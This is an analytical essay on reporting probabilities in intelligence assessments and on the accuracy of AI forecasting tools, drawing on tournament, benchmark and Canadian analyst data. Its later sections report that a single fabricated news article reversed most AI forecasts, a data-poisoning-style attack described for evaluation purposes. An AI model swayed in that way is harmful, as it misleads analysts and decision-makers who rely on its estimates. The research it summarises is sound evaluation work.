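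This result depends on two assumptions. One is that readers take the midpoint of each band, and many do not. A reader who always takes "likely" to mean 75%, the average in Wintle and colleagues' experiment, incurs an average penalty of about 0.011, twice the figure in the table. *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) found that Canadian forecasts lose substantial accuracy if readers rely on their own interpretations of the words.

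The other assumption is that the original estimate is well calibrated. If an AI tool assigns a 78% probability to events that happen only 65% of the time, the penalty is 0.0169 for its own figure and 0.0006 for the midpoint of "likely". Rounding makes well-calibrated estimates less accurate but can make overconfident ones more accurate, so we can't tell from the arithmetic alone whether seven bands are too few.

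### When a small average hides a large loss

Rounding can hurt a decision-maker even when the average Brier penalty is only 0.005. Suppose a government can spend 70 on protective measures that would prevent a loss of 100 if Kestria tests its missile. It should act if the chance of a test is above 70%.

- At 57%, the expected loss from doing nothing is 57, less than the cost of acting, so the government should not act.
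- At 78%, the expected loss from doing nothing is 78, so the government should act.

Estimates of 57% and 78% both count as "likely". A reader who takes the word to mean 67.5% does nothing in either case, which is correct at 57% but has an expected loss of 8 at 78%.

The average cost across the band is only 2, because the reader makes the wrong decision only when the true figure is between 70% and 80%. If the measures cost 40 or 90 instead, "likely" would lead to the right decision everywhere in the band, so a finer estimate would be worth nothing. A more precise estimate is useful when the reader's threshold for acting falls inside the band. Analysts seldom know where that threshold is, and the same assessment may go to several readers with different thresholds.

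This answers part of an objection by Mark Lowenthal, the former official behind the explanatory page in National Intelligence Estimates. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) quotes a textbook passage in which he asked how a 6-in-10 chance differs from a 7-in-10 chance, "beyond greater conviction". A government that should act once the probability reaches 65% would wait at 6 in 10 and act at 7 in 10. His deeper worry was that the analyst is relying on gut feeling either way, in which case the extra precision might be noise.

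Rounding also loses much less information than loose language does. Friedman and colleagues recount that before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30%. They wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success", which he took to mean that the odds were favourable. Under today's lexicon, they would have had to call success "unlikely". Kennedy would not have known whether they meant 30% or 40%, but he would have known that they thought the plan would probably fail.

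### Risks of 5% and below

The Brier score is a poor measure of the harm done by rounding at the bottom of the scale. Chances of 1% and 5% are both "almost no chance", though one is five times the other, and reporting the midpoint of 3% for either adds only 0.0004 to the expected score. If an attack would cost 1,000 and protection against it costs 40, a government should buy the protection when the risk is above 4%. A government that assumes 3% won't buy it. If the true risk is 5%, that mistake has an expected cost of 10, which is more than in the missile example, although the Brier penalty is less than a twentieth as large.

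ICD 203 has no term for probabilities below 1%. An analyst who thinks the chance of an accidental nuclear launch is one in a thousand can either call it "almost no chance", which officially means at least ten times that, or leave out the likelihood. The British term "remote chance" covers such a risk because its range extends down towards zero, but it also covers a one-in-twenty risk.

A numeric estimate could express these differences, but people may not be able to judge them reliably. A forecaster would need several hundred comparable cases before the outcomes could show whether 0.1% or 1% was closer to the truth. Rare catastrophes seldom have such a record, so a figure of 0.1% usually depends on a model or an analogy that the assessment would have to explain.

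### Nearly 890,000 forecasts

The largest test of whether forecasters' finer distinctions contain real information comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that competed in forecasting tournaments sponsored by IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research funding body. Friedman and colleagues analysed 888,328 forecasts made by 1,832 people on 380 yes-or-no questions between 2011 and 2015. The questions included who would win Russia's 2012 presidential election and whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear device before a given date. Participants gave percentages and could revise them. The project randomly assigned some to work in teams and some to receive an hour's training in probability. Each year it named the top 2% of performers "superforecasters".

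The researchers replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its band and measured how much the Brier score worsened. They tested ICD 203's seven bands and seven equal bands, which match an older chart from the National Intelligence Council. They also tested three bands, to represent low, moderate and high confidence, and two bands, to represent phrases such as "we assess", which imply only that something is more likely than not. Because forecasts on the same question are related, the researchers compared average scores for each question instead of treating every forecast as independent.

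The table gives the average worsening, with the median in brackets.

| Forecasters | Average Brier score before rounding | ICD 203's bands | Seven equal bands | Three bands | Two bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.153 | 0.7% (0.9%) | 1.9% (1.2%) | 11.8% (7.3%) | 31.4% (22.1%) |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.189 | 0.5% (0.6%) | 0.5% (0.2%) | 5.9% (3.6%) | 15.0% (9.9%) |
| Trained, working in teams | 0.136 | 0.8% (0.9%) | 3.3% (2.4%) | 17.8% (11.0%) | 48.6% (30.1%) |
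| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 6.1% (1.7%) | 40.4% (10.2%) | 236.1% (54.7%) | 562.0% (141.7%) |

Most forecasters lose very little when their estimates are rounded into the current American bands, set out in ICD 203. The loss of 0.7% is statistically reliable, but smaller than the 2% calculated for evenly spread, perfectly calibrated estimates. One reason is that many forecasts were close to 0% or 100%, where the ICD 203 bands are narrow. Seven equal bands are wider there, which helps explain why rounding into them loses more on average.

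Rounding loses more information when the forecaster is better. Superforecasters lost 6.1% on average under ICD 203, but that figure is large partly because the loss is measured as a percentage. A 1% forecast for an event that does not happen scores 0.0001, and rounding it to 3% gives 0.0009, which is nine times worse but a difference of only 0.0008. A few questions that superforecasters got almost exactly right could therefore have raised the average, and their median loss was only 1.7%.

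Rounding caused losses across the whole probability scale, not just on easy questions where forecasters could safely say 1% or 99%. Friedman and colleagues divided the scale into seven equal bands and measured the loss in each. Across all forecasters, the average loss ranged from 1.3% in the middle band to 4.3% in the second band from either end. Superforecasters also had losses in every band, but these were far larger at the ends (85.8%) than in the middle (1.8%).

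For ordinary forecasters, rounding the most extreme estimates slightly improved the median score. Under a logarithmic scoring rule, which punishes confident mistakes more severely, it also improved the average score. We would expect this if some of them were overconfident. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) found overconfidence of about 3% among the project's forecasters, mainly in their most confident forecasts. Teamwork and training together reduced it to 1%.

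Short-range questions did not explain the loss either. Friedman and colleagues set aside forecasts of at most 5% or at least 95% made within two weeks of a question's closing date. They split the rest into three groups by time horizon and found broadly consistent results in each. A question's region and subject matter did little to predict whether precision would help.

The study is less informative about single percentage points, because nearly half of the forecasts were multiples of ten and another quarter were multiples of five. The results are much better evidence about the difference between 60% and 75% than about the difference between 77% and 78%. They are a good reason to report estimates in steps of five or ten points, but a weaker reason to trust the last digit of an AI tool's estimate.

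### How Canadian analysts did

Tournament participants are mostly amateurs, so evidence from working analysts is especially useful. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, examined 1,514 forecasts from the Canadian unit where Barnes had introduced scores out of ten. Fifteen analysts covering the Middle East and Africa made the forecasts between 2005 and 2011, and their manager reviewed them. The analysts used nine scores: 0, 1, 2.5, 4, 5, 6, 7.5, 9 and 10. The scores appeared in internal versions of the reports but not in the finished ones. Two experts from outside the division judged whether each event had happened.

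The forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.074. The researchers split this into three parts:

Brier score = variance − discrimination + calibration error = 0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016

Variance is the score of someone who always forecasts the overall frequency of events. Discrimination is how well the forecasts separate events that happen from those that do not, and better discrimination lowers the score. The analysts discriminated very well, putting 94% of events on the correct side of 50%. Their forecasts accounted for 76% of the variance in outcomes, compared with about 20% for the best political experts in an earlier study by Philip Tetlock. The questions in the two studies differed, so part of the gap may be due to difficulty.

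Most of the calibration error was underconfidence. The analysts' estimates were about eight points too close to 50% on average, and the problem was worse on harder questions and on those that mattered more to policy. The researchers used a formula to make the forecasts more extreme, then rounded each result to the nearest of the nine original values. This changed 75% to 90%, or "likely" to "very likely" in American terms. The typical gap between forecast and observed frequency fell from 12.7 points to 4.6. Without the rounding, it would have fallen only slightly further, to 4.2.

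A coarse scale was therefore good enough to fix most of the calibration problem. This doesn't show that nine values are enough, because the analysts never recorded anything finer and nobody can recover what they might have distinguished. But the calibration error of 0.016 is about five times the average penalty of 0.0033 for evenly spread estimates in ICD 203's bands. An agency in this position would gain more by telling analysts that they are too cautious than by giving them a finer scale. To find out whether its analysts are too cautious, it would need to record numbers or at least give each word a fixed value. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2017) gave fixed values to the words used in 2,013 forecasts, and again found very good calibration and discrimination with some underconfidence.

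### The case for four bands

Some practitioners want fewer bands. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former American analyst proposes replacing the seven bands with four, one of them "possible" at 30–50%. The analyst argues that four categories would be easier to weigh, so analysts would use them more. The analyst has written and edited thousands of assessments and recalls that only a tiny percentage used the ICD 203 framework, and that some debates over "likely" and "very likely" seemed to make no difference to the customer.

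It is plausible that analysts would be more likely to use a simpler scale. Friedman and colleagues cite a prominent example of analysts not using the existing one. The January 2017 assessment of Russian interference in the US presidential election included a chart of likelihood terms, but its key judgements used none of them and expressed "high" or "moderate" confidence instead. A precise scale is not useful if analysts ignore it, though the tournament data cannot show whether they would use a simpler one. Ease of use is a weaker reason to simplify the scale for AI drafts, since software can apply seven categories as easily as four.

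The tournament also offers some support for using fewer bands. For each question, the researchers looked for the smallest number of equal bands that caused no detectable loss. The average was 6.1, and seven were enough for 58% of questions. When they ran the same test on individuals, superforecasters needed 11.3 bands on average, but the regression results imply fewer than four for a typical participant who was not a superforecaster. That figure is low partly because small losses are hard to detect in one person's record. An hour's training and working in a team both raised the number of bands a person needed, while education and numeracy made little difference.

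The evidence does not support The Cipher Brief's third claim, that four bands would be more accurate. The Cipher Brief says analysts now have to judge probability in five-point steps, but "likely" and "unlikely" are each 25 points wide. Wider bands contain the truth more often but tell the reader less. For example, a forecast of "between 0% and 100%" is never wrong but gives no information. For evenly spread estimates, four equal bands would have an average penalty of 0.0052, against 0.0033 for the current seven. In the tournament, going from seven equal bands to three raised the average loss from 1.9% to 11.8%, and the loss with four would presumably fall between those figures.

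### From tournaments to intelligence questions

The tournament forecasters gave percentages, which the researchers later converted to bands. Analysts who begin with words might not have equally informative numbers in mind. Friedman and colleagues reply that anyone choosing between "likely" and "very likely" must already have some idea where the judgement falls on the scale. That is a reasonable point about choosing a band, but it does not show that the analyst can place a judgement within one.

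Tournament participants also made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the question closed, while intelligence assessments often concern events years away. The Canadian forecasts extended to about a year, and their quality did not differ measurably between horizons shorter and longer than six months. Neither study supports fine distinctions about events five or ten years away.

Many intelligence questions concern existing facts rather than future events, such as whether a state already has a weapons programme or who is hiding in a particular building. Friedman and colleagues expect precision to be at least as useful for these questions as for forecasts, since the analyst does not have to allow for future changes, but they had no data to test this. Precision might instead be less useful, because the other side may be deceiving the analyst and the truth may stay hidden for decades,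 leaving analysts with little feedback on whether the judgements they rate at 80% are right 80% of the time.

The volunteers were not representative of analysts either. Professionals usually have more training, closer colleagues and secret information, which might help them make finer distinctions. The Canadian results suggest that good analysts can be accurate enough for precision to be worthwhile.

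The wording of the question may matter most. IARPA wrote its questions so that judges could tell how they had turned out, but about a fifth of the Canadian forecasts with numbers were too vague to judge clearly. ODNI asks analysts to be clear about an outcome's timing and nature as well as its likelihood, and a percentage covers only the likelihood. If a draft gives a 78% chance that Kestria's relations with its neighbour will "deteriorate", two readers can agree on the number and still expect different events.

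## How accurate are AI probability estimates?

Reporting 78% instead of "likely" helps a reader only if the tool can distinguish a 78% chance from a 60% one. On public questions about elections, markets and wars, the best AI systems now forecast about as accurately as the best people. It is much less certain that they match the best people on the questions intelligence agencies ask, and their accuracy depends partly on how they produce their estimates.

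### Where the number comes from

A language model is a program that has learned from a great deal of text to predict the next word or part of a word. The easiest way to get a probability from one is to ask for it. A typical prompt, from *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026), requires a number between 0 and 1 "UNDER ALL CIRCUMSTANCES" and tells the model to give the base rate (how often such events usually happen) if it cannot answer. Someone who receives an answer of 0.3 can't tell whether the model weighed evidence about this event or gave the base rate. Another of the paper's prompts also asks for the model's confidence in its probability, but that stated confidence needs to be tested separately.

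According to *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* (2026), fine-tuning, the further training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant, could also bias the probabilities a model states, even if better ones are implicit in its internal workings. To address this, the paper proposes asking for decisions as well as probabilities and comparing the two. For example, a tool that gives a Kestrian missile test a 78% probability should also recommend a precaution that is worth taking above 70%. If it advises against the precaution, its advice is inconsistent with its estimate.

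Researchers can read a model's token probabilities instead of asking it for a number. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next. If "Yes" gets 0.72 and "No" gets 0.18 after a question about the missile test, the implied chance is 0.72/0.90, or 80%. But this measures how likely a word is to come next, which depends on the phrasing as well as the evidence. A model that reasons at length has usually settled on an answer before it states one, so the figure may be close to 100% even when the reasoning expressed considerable doubt. Some commercial providers also don't disclose token probabilities.

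Another method is to ask the model the same yes-or-no question many times and count the answers. If 78 answers out of 100 are "yes", the estimate is 78%. This measures how stable the model's answer is, which is not the same as how likely the event is. A model that consistently judges an event 55% likely could answer "yes" every time, and the estimate would then be 100%.

The strongest systems search for news and combine forecasts from many runs. In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) rebuilt two of them from published accounts. In the AIA Forecaster, ten agents each run up to six searches and commit to a forecast. A supervising model then examines their disagreements, searches again, and replaces their average with its own figure only if its confidence is high. The other system, from xAI, averages eight independent forecasts. Averaging cancels random differences between runs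 but not errors that the runs share, so ten agents that read the same false report may all be wrong.

### The newest results

ForecastBench is an ongoing test made up of yes-or-no questions about future events. Each round has 500 questions. Half are "dataset questions" that software generates from databases on subjects such as share prices, economic statistics and armed conflicts. The other half are "market questions" from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and more of these require judgement about one-off events.

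In its July 2026 announcement *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, reports that several AI systems are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, generates sub-questions and searches, gathers recent news and combines forecasts from several models. A test of whether it and the superforecasters were equally accurate gave a p-value of 0.41, so the data show no real sign of a difference. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16, which is also compatible with equal accuracy but leaves more room for a human lead.

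AI forecasts have improved quickly. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* found that superforecasters were still clearly ahead. AI had already passed the public, whose median forecast had fallen from second place to 22nd in a year. The institute's later update, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, projected parity with superforecasters for November 2026, but the institute announced parity about four months before that date.

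| Date | Questions | Superforecasters' Brier score | Best AI system's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | all | 0.081 | 0.101 |
| April 2026 | market questions | 0.039 | 0.059 |
| August 2026 | market questions | 0.060 | 0.055 |

These scores are adjusted for question difficulty and are comparable only within a row. The April figures come from Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. The August figures are converted from the Brier Index, (1 − √Brier score) × 100, which ForecastBench now publishes. On the index, 100 is perfect and 50 is an uninformed guess, according to Epoch AI. The superforecasters' score got worse between April and August although their forecasts stayed the same. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's data, attributes this to a rescaling step that changes with the pool of questions.

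The human forecasts are the weakest part of the comparison. Thirty-nine superforecasters answered once, in July 2024, and only 57 of their market questions have resolved. AI systems have since answered entirely different questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving AI systems with human forecasts from two years ago. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the institute lists the same weakness among its own caveats and planned a new human round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment adds that the superforecasters worked quickly and without teams, so their results probably understate what they can do.

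### How much comes from the market price

A good score is also less impressive if the outcomes were easy to predict. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) tests models on 3,000 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket and stresses that a low Brier score alone does not show that a model extracted information from a question. If 10% of events happen, a forecaster who always answers 10% scores 0.09 without reading the questions.

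On ForecastBench's market questions, participants see the market's price from ten days before the forecast is due, and that price is already a good forecast. Dominus compared 527 entries with that price and found that 442 did significantly worse and none demonstrably beat it after he corrected for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Comparing the two is still fair because both had seen the price, but it does not show how well either could forecast without it.

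ForecastBench tests its baseline models, which lack the tools of the leading systems, on the same questions with and without the prediction market price. Their typical Brier Index was 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, barely better than always answering 50%. Submitting the price itself as the forecast would have scored 70.9. No prediction market covers a secret weapons programme, so an agency's tool would have no such price to use. But it could have search and classified reporting, which the baseline models lacked, so 51.5 is a reason for caution about plain models more than an estimate of how that tool would score.

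The tournaments of Metaculus, a forecasting site, have a fresher human comparison. Its team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI bots answer the same new questions each season. In spring 2026 there were 99 such questions, and the bots could not see the professionals' forecasts. For a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two teams gave to the actual outcome. Negative scores mean that the professionals did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the scores so far:

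| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did, in relative terms. At −0.26 the gap is about a quarter of one per cent, and chance could easily explain it (p = 0.935). Individual professionals still have an edge, since people took the top four places in the summer's combined ranking. A larger team of all 274 bots scored worse, at −12.08, presumably because it included weaker bots.

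In the separate Metaculus Cup, bots held five of the top ten places in August 2026, including first. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies involved, thinks language models are now close to matching the best human forecasters. A year earlier, de Neufville had written that they could not compete.

Most of these winners are specialised systems. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind them. An AI "coworker" in an analyst's word processor is more likely to be a general model than a forecasting system with a team of agents. Its maker's reputation, or even its ability to write a good assessment, is therefore poor evidence that its 78% estimate deserves as much trust as a specialised system's.

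### How past events leak answers

Testing a model on past events is quicker than waiting for future ones, but the model may have read about the outcome in training. A question about whether a country would enter recession by the end of 2023 tests memory if the training data runs to 2025. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) measures this leakage by comparing a model's errors on questions that resolved before and after its training cutoff, adjusting for the questions' difficulty. If the errors before the cutoff are smaller than the model's legitimate information could explain, the paper counts the difference as leakage.

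Telling the model to ignore later events does not work. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) explains that models cannot reliably date their own knowledge. The paper's method instead breaks the model's reasoning into separate claims, dates each one, and allows only verified claims into the final forecast.

Search engines can leak answers even when researchers restrict results by date. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a search that returned an article about the mechanics of the US Electoral College. The article was relevant to the query only because of the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, which it did not report.

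The choice of questions can also reveal the answers. Suppose a researcher in 2026 asks a model to pretend it is 2024 and predict whether Kestria will test a missile by 2030. The researcher can score this question in 2026 only if the test has already happened, so including the question reveals that the answer is yes, even to a model that has never read about Kestria.

Live tests avoid these problems by collecting forecasts before anyone knows the outcome. But they take months or years to produce results, and developers may have replaced the model by then, so the best evidence on AI forecasting usually concerns a system at least slightly older than the one an agency would buy.

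### Overconfidence and underconfidence

ForecastBench and Metaculus rank systems by overall accuracy, which reflects both calibration and discrimination (how well forecasts separate events that happen from those that don't). *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which introduced the live test Prophet Arena, therefore measures calibration error separately from forecasting loss. It also measures whether the forecasts would have made money against the market. A system can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

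No single correction suits all current systems. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026), a study of models' reasoning about an unfolding geopolitical crisis, found that some tended to give assertive estimates such as 0.95 or 1.00 while others were more cautious. Systems that average many runs are often too cautious, because the average stays too close to 50% when each run has found only part of the evidence. The AIA Forecaster corrects for this by moving its probabilities further from 50%, much as Mandel and Barnes did with the Canadian analysts' forecasts.

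AI models are particularly weak at handling conflicting evidence. When Zhang and Stadie gave models two fabricated articles that pointed in opposite directions, the models made confident forecasts in one direction or the other, rather than becoming more uncertain as the researchers had expected. The models' written explanations mentioned the conflict, but their probabilities did not reflect it. An analyst who checks only whether an AI draft mentions the contrary report would miss this error.

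Some scoring methods also reward overconfidence. *Fog of War* summarises accuracy as one minus the average absolute difference between probability and outcome, and warns that assertive estimates can inflate the result. If the true chance of a missile test is 78%, a model that reports 78% has an expected absolute error of 2 × 0.78 × 0.22, or 0.34. A model that reports 100% has an expected error of only 0.22. The Brier score correctly favours the first model, with an expected score of 0.17 against 0.22 for the second. An agency that compares vendors by average absolute error could choose the most overconfident tool.

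### Runs and wording

The same model can give different answers to the same question, because most systems choose each token partly at random. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) had a model make economic forecasts for 6,075 survey responses, three times each. About 4% of the variance in the 18,225 forecasts came from differences between repeated runs, and the rest came from differences between cases. Because the standard deviation is the square root of the variance, the standard deviation between repeated runs was √0.04, or 20%, of the overall standard deviation. If the same proportion held for probabilities with an overall standard deviation of 25 points, repeated answers to one question would have a standard deviation of five points, so a tool could easily give 73% in one run and 83% in another.

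*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) found that models forecast less accurately when the prompt asked for the forecast as part of a narrative, even with the same news articles. An AI tool may therefore be less accurate if it produces a probability while writing a paragraph for a minister than if it forecasts first and drafts afterwards.

Country names can also change an AI's estimate. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) proposes a test for this, using material that resembles an intelligence file: 31 historical cases, 76 expert assessments and 736 simulation runs. An AI agent estimates the chance that an attacker achieves decisive success. The data are identical each time, but the attacker and target are China and Taiwan, Turkey and Cyprus, or two unnamed states. Real names bring in relevant knowledge from outside the file, so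 a difference between the answers would not necessarily be bias. An analyst could still use it to see how much of the estimate came from the reporting and how much from what the model had learned about the countries.

### Do related estimates fit together?

Probabilities should also be coherent, which agencies can check without waiting for any outcome. The chance that Kestria tests a missile and the chance that it does not must add up to 100%. The chance of a test by 30 June cannot be higher than the chance of one by 31 December, because any test by 30 June also happens by 31 December.

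*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) turns such rules into scores by imagining a trader who bets against the forecaster. If the forecasts contradict each other, the trader can profit whatever happens. Let a be the forecast for an event and b the forecast for its negation. The size of the contradiction is:

V = −2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

V is zero when the probabilities given for an event happening (a) and not happening (b) add up to 1. If an AI tool gives 78% for a test and, in a separate session, 30% for no test, V is about 0.008. The trader's break-even price is 74%, between the 78% the tool stated and the 70% implied by its other answer. The four-point gap between 78% and 74% suggests that the second digit is unreliable.

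Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, ran a much larger check on a model from August 2025. They had GPT-5 play the part of 553 participants from an earlier study and give 43,134 estimates of how likely Joe Biden or Donald Trump was to win various states in 2020. The sum of its probabilities for the two candidates in a single state differed from 100% by an average of 0.004 percentage points, compared with about 25 points for the human participants. But the model could see its last seven answers, and the questions about single states came together at the start, so it could often have subtracted its earlier answer from 100. An agency's tool would not have this help if analysts asked it each question in a separate query.

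GPT-5 made more mistakes with combined events. In about 19% of its estimates for one result "and" another, it gave the combination a higher probability than at least one of its parts, which is impossible. It made the opposite mistake with "or" at about the same rate, giving the combination a lower probability than one of its parts. People broke these rules in nearly 60% of cases. The study did not include deadlines, but they follow similar logic. A 19% error rate makes automatic checks worthwhile, though estimates that pass them can still be wrong.

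### From public questions to intelligence

Public tests contain many questions that are easier than a typical intelligence problem. Dominus found that half of ForecastBench's market questions had prices within five points of 0% or 100%, so their outcomes already seemed close to settled. Intelligence customers more often need estimates on questions with little data and probabilities near the middle of the scale. AI systems now rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions that include novel events, so Good Judgment's Warren Hatch overstates the problem when he argues that machines are "backward looking by definition" when data are sparse and conditions are changing. But the leading systems search large amounts of public news, while an analyst may have only four reports and a satellite image.

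Deception is a more serious problem. In Zhang and Stadie's experiments with current models from five companies, adding one fabricated news article to the model's material reversed 74–82% of the forecasts it contradicted. *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) found similar vulnerability on 500 ForecastBench questions. Average accuracy may not reveal the damage, because the false article sometimes points towards the right answer. A classified system is harder for outsiders to reach, but foreign governments also deceive intelligence agencies through double agents, decoys and staged communications. A tool's past accuracy on public questions therefore offers little protection when an opponent has a reason to mislead it.

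Vague outcomes make AI forecasts hard to score, just as they left about a fifth of the Canadian forecasts too unclear to judge. *Fog of War* labels events by whether they had happened when its observation period ended, and acknowledges that a shorter or longer period could change some labels. AI may also be worse at writing questions than at answering them. In trial runs, Good Judgment found that models wrote ambiguous criteria for resolving questions and assumed that data existed when it did not.

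Policymakers often want conditional judgements too, such as how sanctions would change the chance that Kestria tests a missile. Alexander thinks one of the main things still to learn about AI is how well it answers conditional questions. Such forecasts are hard to score because only one of the possible conditions occurs. If the government imposes sanctions, nobody can observe what Kestria would have done without them.

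None of these public tests uses classified reporting. The *Fog of War* study, which uses a public crisis, and the China–Taiwan file, which uses constructed data, come closest. Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026) argue in *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* that forecasting methods can complement the intelligence community's directives and existing techniques. Their argument gives agencies a reason to run such tests on their own questions, but it is not evidence of how well their AI tools would perform.

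### When five percentage points mean nothing

An agency can test fairly quickly whether a five-point difference is larger than its tool's random variation by asking the tool the same question at least ten times, with the same evidence and several equivalent wordings, and calculating the standard deviation of the answers. If the tool's average estimates for two events are equal, the difference between single estimates for them has a standard deviation √2 times that of a single estimate. The table assumes that the answers are roughly normally distributed.

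| Standard deviation between runs | Chance that two equal estimates differ by at least 5 points in single runs | Runs to average for each estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | under 0.1% | 1 |
| 2 points | 8% | 2 |
| 3 points | 24% | 3 |
| 5 points | 48% | 8 |
| 10 points | 72% | 31 |

The last column gives the number of runs to average for each estimate to bring the chance of a spurious five-point difference below 5%. A single run is enough only if the standard deviation is at most about 1.8 points. In the example based on *CFOs Meet LLMs*, it is five points. With that much spread, single answers of 80% for one event and 75% for another are almost useless for showing that the first is more likely, but the same gap between averages of eight runs could show that the tool rates the first event higher.

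Averaging does not fix poor calibration. Suppose a tool reports 80% where a coarser scale would give 75%. The finer figure improves the expected Brier score only if events rated 80% happen more than 77.5% of the time. If the tool overestimates their probability by more than 2.5 points, the extra precision makes the expected score worse.

To measure calibration this precisely, an agency would need about 530 resolved forecasts near 75% and another 530 near 80%, enough for a five-point difference in observed frequency to be statistically significant. The Canadian unit recorded 1,514 forecasts in six years, spread across the whole probability scale. An agency with a smaller record can measure its tool's random variation within a day, but it would have to rely on public tests for evidence of calibration, and their questions differ from its own.

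## Do AI systems use probability words as the standard defines them?

An AI tool with a sound estimate of 78% still misleads its reader if it calls the event "very likely". To use the lexicon properly, a tool may have to work out roughly what probability "likely" stands for in someone else's report, choose a word for a number it is given, or choose a word for its own estimate. Current models are fairly good at interpreting the words but less reliable at choosing them, especially to express their own uncertainty.

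### Reading a word as a number

In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models what probability each of 11 expressions stands for. The models ranged from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to small open ones such as Mistral-7B. With one prompt, the models had to give a single number from 0 to 100, and with the other they also had to give a reason in three or four sentences. Each model answered each prompt ten times. The researchers compared the answers with a human benchmark that Frederick Mosteller and Cleo Youtz compiled in 1990 from 20 earlier studies.

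On average, the models put the expressions in the same order as people and placed "impossible", "even chance" and "certain" almost exactly where people do. They tended to give the other words higher probabilities than people did. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51% among the models and 37% among people. This gap matters little for ICD 203, whose table omits the word. People also disagree about what "possible" means, with some taking it to mean almost zero and others about 50%.

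Most models also gave "unlikely" and "improbable" higher numbers than people do. The excess was about two points larger than for "likely" and "probable", but that difference was only borderline significant and disappeared when the prompt asked for reasons. Wintle and colleagues found that the public reads "unlikely" as well below the middle of its official band, so a somewhat higher number is closer to ICD 203 and not necessarily an error. This study measured only agreement with ordinary readers, not with ICD 203.

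Asking for reasons usually made a model's ten answers more alike, but it increased the differences between models. The study does not establish why, but one plausible explanation is that writing out a reason commits a model to one interpretation of the word, and different models commit to different ones. The exceptions included GPT-5.4 nano, whose explanations of "impossible" sometimes supported a figure near zero, sometimes 50% and once 90%. In one run, GPT-OSS-20B assigned 1% to "almost certain" because it had estimated how often the prompt's odd punctuation would occur in ordinary text. Several stronger models became less consistent about "possible", perhaps because explaining the word brought out its competing meanings.

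Petridis and colleagues also gave a model a random number, asked for a word or short phrase to describe it, and then asked in a separate query what number that phrase stood for. They measured error as the average gap between the two numbers over 150 trials.

| Model | Average round-trip error |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.5 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.6 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0 points |
| Gemma4 8B | 20.7 points |
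| *Always answering 50* | *25 points* |
| Qwen-14B | 26.3 points |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 26.8 points |
| Mistral-7B | 27.0 points |
| Llama3-8B | 27.7 points |

Some error is unavoidable, because there are fewer phrases than numbers. Someone who used ICD 203's seven bands perfectly, and always read a word back as the middle of its band, would be off by about 4.7 points on average. GPT-5.5 did about as well with its own phrases. Four models did worse than they would have by always answering 50. Mistral-7B was the only one whose answers the researchers could not distinguish from chance under any of their statistical corrections, though the result for Llama3-8B was borderline. Smaller models generally did worse than larger ones from the same family, so an agency that runs a small model on its own secure hardware has particular reason to test it.

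A model could score perfectly on the round trip and still break the directive every time, for example if it always converted an 85% chance to "likely" and "likely" back to 85%.

*An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) compared how language models and 123 survey respondents interpreted 17 expressions of probability. GPT-3.5 differed significantly from people on 11 of them and GPT-4 on 12. GPT-4's median differed from the human median by 15 points for "likely" and 10 points for "probable", although ICD 203 treats the two words as synonyms.

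*Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (Belem, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models can interpret another speaker's uncertainty. A typical question gave a sentence such as "Sonia believes it is unlikely it will rain today" and asked how probable Sonia thought rain was. Seven of the ten models matched the most common human answers better than individual people typically did. But when the statements were ones the models could recognise as true or false, that knowledge affected their answers. Six of the best models rated the same expressions seven points lower, on average, for false statements than for true ones. The difference was much smaller for people.

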